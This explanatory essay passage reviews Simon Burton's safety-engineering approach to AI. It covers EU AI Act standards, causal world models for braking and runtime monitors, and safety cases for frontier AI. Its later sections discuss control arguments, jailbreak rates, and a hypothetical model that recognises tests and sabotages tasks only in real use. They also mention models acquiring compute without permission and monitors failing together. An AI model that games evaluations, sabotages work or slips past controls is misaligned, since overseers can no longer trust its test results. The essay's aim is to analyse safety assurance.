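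Sector law can also leave people waiting for protection. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to concern about overlapping rules. The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their objection shows that it's risky to move a product out of the general rules before the sector has its own, but not that sector rules are worse in the long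 run.

Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. These standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

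More standards won't necessarily close the gap that Burton and McDermid described. A quality-management standard mainly covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow one carefully and still not know how many pedestrians its system can acceptably fail to detect. At a seminar in October 2025, Mathias Verbeke of KU Leuven said that the European standards covered the "what" and the "why" but were vague on the "how", according to The SCSC Newsletter's *Complying with the EU AI ACT* (2026). Burton wants the law to leave the "how" open, but he and his colleagues also called for more specific guidance in supporting documents that experts can update quickly. ISO PAS 8800 provides some of this guidance for cars.

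Burton and McDermid also thought regulators could use the Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new AI systems, to test their own rules, and could apply the three-layer framework to look for risks beyond the technology. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. For cars, though, the sandbox articles apply only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the high-risk requirements, so carmakers' access also depends on the sector rules.

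## How far does Burton's approach reach towards general AI, and how does it differ from ML-centred safety research?

Burton has published little about general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which people can use for many tasks that weren't specified in advance. His work has broadened since 2023 but still centres on machines that can physically hurt someone. Other safety engineers, many of them his colleagues at York, have done most of the work on applying safety cases to chatbots and AI agents, and they disagree about parts of it.

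### From narrow AI to agents

In their 2023 paper on automated driving, Burton and McDermid considered only "narrow AI", meaning ML for specific tasks in a well-defined context. They left out end-to-end learning, where a single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They wrote that both raised open issues that needed much more research and public debate.

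They were stricter about systems that adapt their own goals. They thought nobody should consider such systems for safety-related tasks in open environments, even if they were feasible, because engineers would have to show that the goals stayed appropriate as they changed. These exclusions made their proposal for step-by-step deployment possible.

In the University of York profile of July 2024, Burton said that safe AI is not only about the existential risk from runaway superintelligent systems, a subject he associated with "more dystopian minded" researchers. But he added that "we should not underestimate this risk either". He wanted more attention for AI that can already injure its users or bystanders, for instance in hospitals and on roads. He didn't say how anyone would assure a superintelligent system.

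Burton extended his principles to ships and industrial robots in a 2026 paper. That is a fairly small step, since engineers can list a ship's hazards and operating conditions much as they can a car's. He also expects the safety of agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out sequences of actions themselves, to be very hard to assure. An agent that chooses its own intermediate steps is closer to the systems he advised against in 2023, even if a person still sets its overall goal.

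General-purpose AI is also moving into Burton's own field. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that developers are already working to put language models, and related models that handle images, into self-driving vehicles. Even a safety engineer who works only on cars may therefore have to assess such models.

### A causal model of a slippery road

Burton would prefer AI built on world models that people can inspect. A world model is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, used to predict what will happen next. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that current world models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions and safety limits that an assessor needs to see.

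Burton's group, which includes Zou, has proposed *structural causal world models* to supply them. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes models that people can read and machines can check. Their variables cover the environment, the context and the system's internal state. Each model combines rules that must hold, probabilities and causal links.

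Take a car that has to stop for an obstacle. A very small model might contain rain, the friction between tyres and road, the car's speed, its reaction time, and how far ahead its sensors can see. Rain lowers the friction and also makes the car slow down. The stopping distance d then follows from the speed v, the reaction time t, the friction μ and gravity g:

d = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × g)

The safety rule is that d must not exceed the distance the sensors can see.

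Suppose the reaction time is half a second. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car doing 72 km/h stops in about 35 m. In rain the coefficient falls to 0.4, but the car slows to 50 km/h and stops in about 32 m. Someone who looked only at friction and stopping distance would conclude that cars stop in slightly shorter distances on slippery roads.

Then a lorry spills diesel on a dry road. The friction is 0.4 again, but it isn't raining, so the car keeps going at 72 km/h and needs 61 m to stop.

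With a causal model, engineers can estimate the effect of the spill before it happens. They set the friction to 0.4, cut its usual link to rain and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In causal inference, the field associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is called an *intervention*. A statistical model that included speed could also give the right answer, but engineers would have to know to hold speed fixed, which they can learn from the causal links.

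They also use the same equation for a runtime monitor. If the sensors have a range of 50 m, a car doing 72 km/h needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.51. The monitor makes a cautious estimate of the friction, perhaps from wheel slip, and compares it with that threshold. If the estimate drops to 0.4, the car has to slow to about 64 km/h. Testers can also concentrate on conditions close to the threshold. Zou complains that testing, monitoring and the safety case often rely on different models with conflicting assumptions.

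The monitor can still fail if something important is missing from the model. For example, a perfect friction estimate won't help if the car is towing a heavy trailer that the model leaves out. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model cannot represent. The monitor may also share a weakness with the system it is supposed to protect, a danger that *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises. If one camera both detects pedestrians and judges how wet the road is, a dirty lens can make both functions fail.

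Burton admits that scaling is a problem. A short physics formula describes braking, but no such formula predicts whether a child will run out from behind a van. Without a formula, modelling a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can require up to 1,024 probabilities, and with twenty causes the limit rises to more than a million. Modellers can reduce these numbers by assuming that some causes act independently, but then they need evidence for those assumptions. For a language model that answers questions about anything, it isn't clear which variables to include.

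The group developed the proposal under Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA wants to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. The programme is close to a family of proposals called *guaranteed safe AI*. These combine a formal specification of what must never happen, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that proves those actions meet the specification.

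In the braking example, the verifier might prove that the car never drives too fast for the friction. The proof would hold only inside the model, so it wouldn't protect against the trailer. Proofs are easier to trust where people can define the whole environment, and they can come closer to doing that for software. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22m to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct.

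### Judging the model or the system

ML-centred safety research focuses mainly on the model itself, through training, evaluation and interpretation. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked at York, described the divide in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Safety engineers set requirements for current systems and collect evidence that the systems meet them. The other community worries about AI smarter than people and how to give it goals that match people's. The two communities were never completely separate. Ward calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a seminal overview for the second community, and Burton cited it in his 2022 paper on causal models.

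In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the two kinds of work "downstream" and "upstream". Downstream work assesses a system in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot may be the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to disable it before they start work.

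Upstream safety assesses what a model can do, regardless of where people use it. Google DeepMind, for example, set thresholds for abilities such as automating cyber-attacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. McDermid and colleagues say that a capability like this is not yet a hazard, since a model able to acquire resources and run more copies of itself could cause many kinds of harm or could just produce pictures of cats. That example understates the danger, because a model that obtains computers without permission has already got past controls that other safety arguments may depend on.

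The two groups also use different evidence. Downstream engineers trace how faults combine to cause an accident, then design the system so that no single failure can cause one. Upstream researchers rely heavily on benchmarks and on *red teaming*, in which experts attack the model to find its weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues know of no proposed "underlying safety science" for this work. They also note that in some tests, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) succeeded tens of percent of the time, while safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. But they add that the comparison depends on what a successful jailbreak leads to. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem matters much less than one that produces instructions for a weapon.

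Burton is mainly concerned with injury to users and bystanders. Upstream frameworks put more weight on deliberate misuse, political manipulation and loss of control over the model. It is harder to set a numerical target for these harms, such as one event in ten million hours, partly because the worst have never happened and partly because attackers look for weak points on purpose.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call aligning opaque models an "intractable problem". They would instead treat the AI as an untrusted black box and put independent checks around it. Burton hasn't gone that far, since his safety arguments use evidence about the training data and the model's weaknesses as well as about outside checks. Bloomfield and Rushby also considered AGI remote in October 2025, a judgement that looks weaker after another year of rapid progress,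 but their case for outside checks doesn't depend on it.

Habli and colleagues try to join the two kinds of work. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and their argument has four connected parts. For an autonomous ship whose language model plans its voyages, they might look like this:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains who accepted the trade-offs.
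- The system argument covers the whole ship, including what happens if the planner proposes a course through shallow water.
- The purpose-specific argument covers the model as its developers adapted it for planning voyages.
- The general-purpose argument covers the original language model, including its dangerous capabilities, its guardrails and the results of red teaming.

It is hard to get useful information from the last part to the others. McDermid and colleagues suggest starting from known kinds of failure, such as *distributional shift*, where conditions in use differ from those in training. For a car, engineers would ask whether the differences between German and French roads could make it steer dangerously, and then look at particular signs, their meanings and their sizes. McDermid and colleagues say that how to do this for general-purpose models still needs research.

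### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues made an early argument for writing safety cases for frontier AI. They noted that safety cases are used in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, but acknowledged that it was largely unclear what one for frontier AI would look like.

Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument the same year. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), that existing measures would prevent one (control), or that the model reliably behaves as intended even though it could do great harm (trustworthiness). For very capable models, the developer might instead rely on another AI's judgement that the model is safe (deference). McDermid and colleagues think deference is the most vulnerable to common mode failures, where two components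 fail in the same way at the same time. If both AIs learned from the same data, they may well miss the same problems.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this research uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Much of it is about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and relies mainly on testing for dangerous behaviour. They point to aircraft engines, which engineers test for bird strikes, but whose safety case also rests on design decisions made long before the test. They argue that a frontier safety case should likewise cover choices about training data, architecture and company organisation, and continue until the developer retires the model.

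Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't use the method's record in other industries to justify it if they leave most of the method out. That record is also less solid than it sounds. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. They also mention the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. A review after the loss highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

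York's researchers don't agree on every remedy. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a red team write a "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues thought this kind of dialectic argument might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues replied that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Habli co-wrote both the McDermid and Feakins papers.

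### No bounded domain

A car's safety case depends on an operational design domain, which a general-purpose model lacks. The same model might summarise a contract, suggest a drug dose and write software. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, accept that such systems can fall outside the scope of assurance methods that depend on context.

The car industry has faced a small version of this problem. Its standards allow a supplier to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid or one of his colleagues advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit at every wheel, on the rear axle, or in several other arrangements. Covering all the possible uses was harder than analysing one specific design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so it is unrealistic to expect to list them all.

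The safety engineers respond by assessing the system that contains the model. This works well for the ship, whose operators know what the planner is for and can check its routes against a chart. It works less well for a general assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it isn't easy to specify or check for correct behaviour in a generic language model that can act on a computer.

An operator can still set some boundaries, for example by letting an agent read a calendar but not send money. This limits the damage the agent can do directly, but it doesn't prevent a user from asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous and getting a correct answer. That harm comes from the model's capability and depends much less on the setting, so upstream tests of the model are the right evidence to start with.

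### A model that recognises a test

Burton's methods for test data assume that a system treats a test like any other input. This is true of a pedestrian detector, even when its test images are unrepresentative, but a language model might behave better because someone is evaluating it.

Suppose a model sabotages 2% of certain tasks in real use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 500 and sabotage about ten of those, so evaluators would measure a sabotage rate of 0.1%. The true rate is twenty times higher, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

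Feakins and colleagues' answer is to rely less on final tests and more on evidence from the whole of development. This is persuasive for an aircraft engine, because engineers understand why a stronger blade survives a bird strike. Developers understand much less about how a change in training affects a model's honesty. For this answer to work for AI, safety engineers would need better explanations of how models behave, which many ML-centred researchers are trying to produce.

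Outside checks are a more immediate answer. A system that blocks an agent from deleting backups works whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. Bloomfield and Rushby want checkers that differ from the AI they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. But they accept that many checkers will have to use AI themselves, which brings back the danger of common mode failures.

Outsiders have begun to examine arguments of this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe. METR was more critical of a later Anthropic report, which argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research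 and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The report's argument covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so a more capable model would need a new argument.
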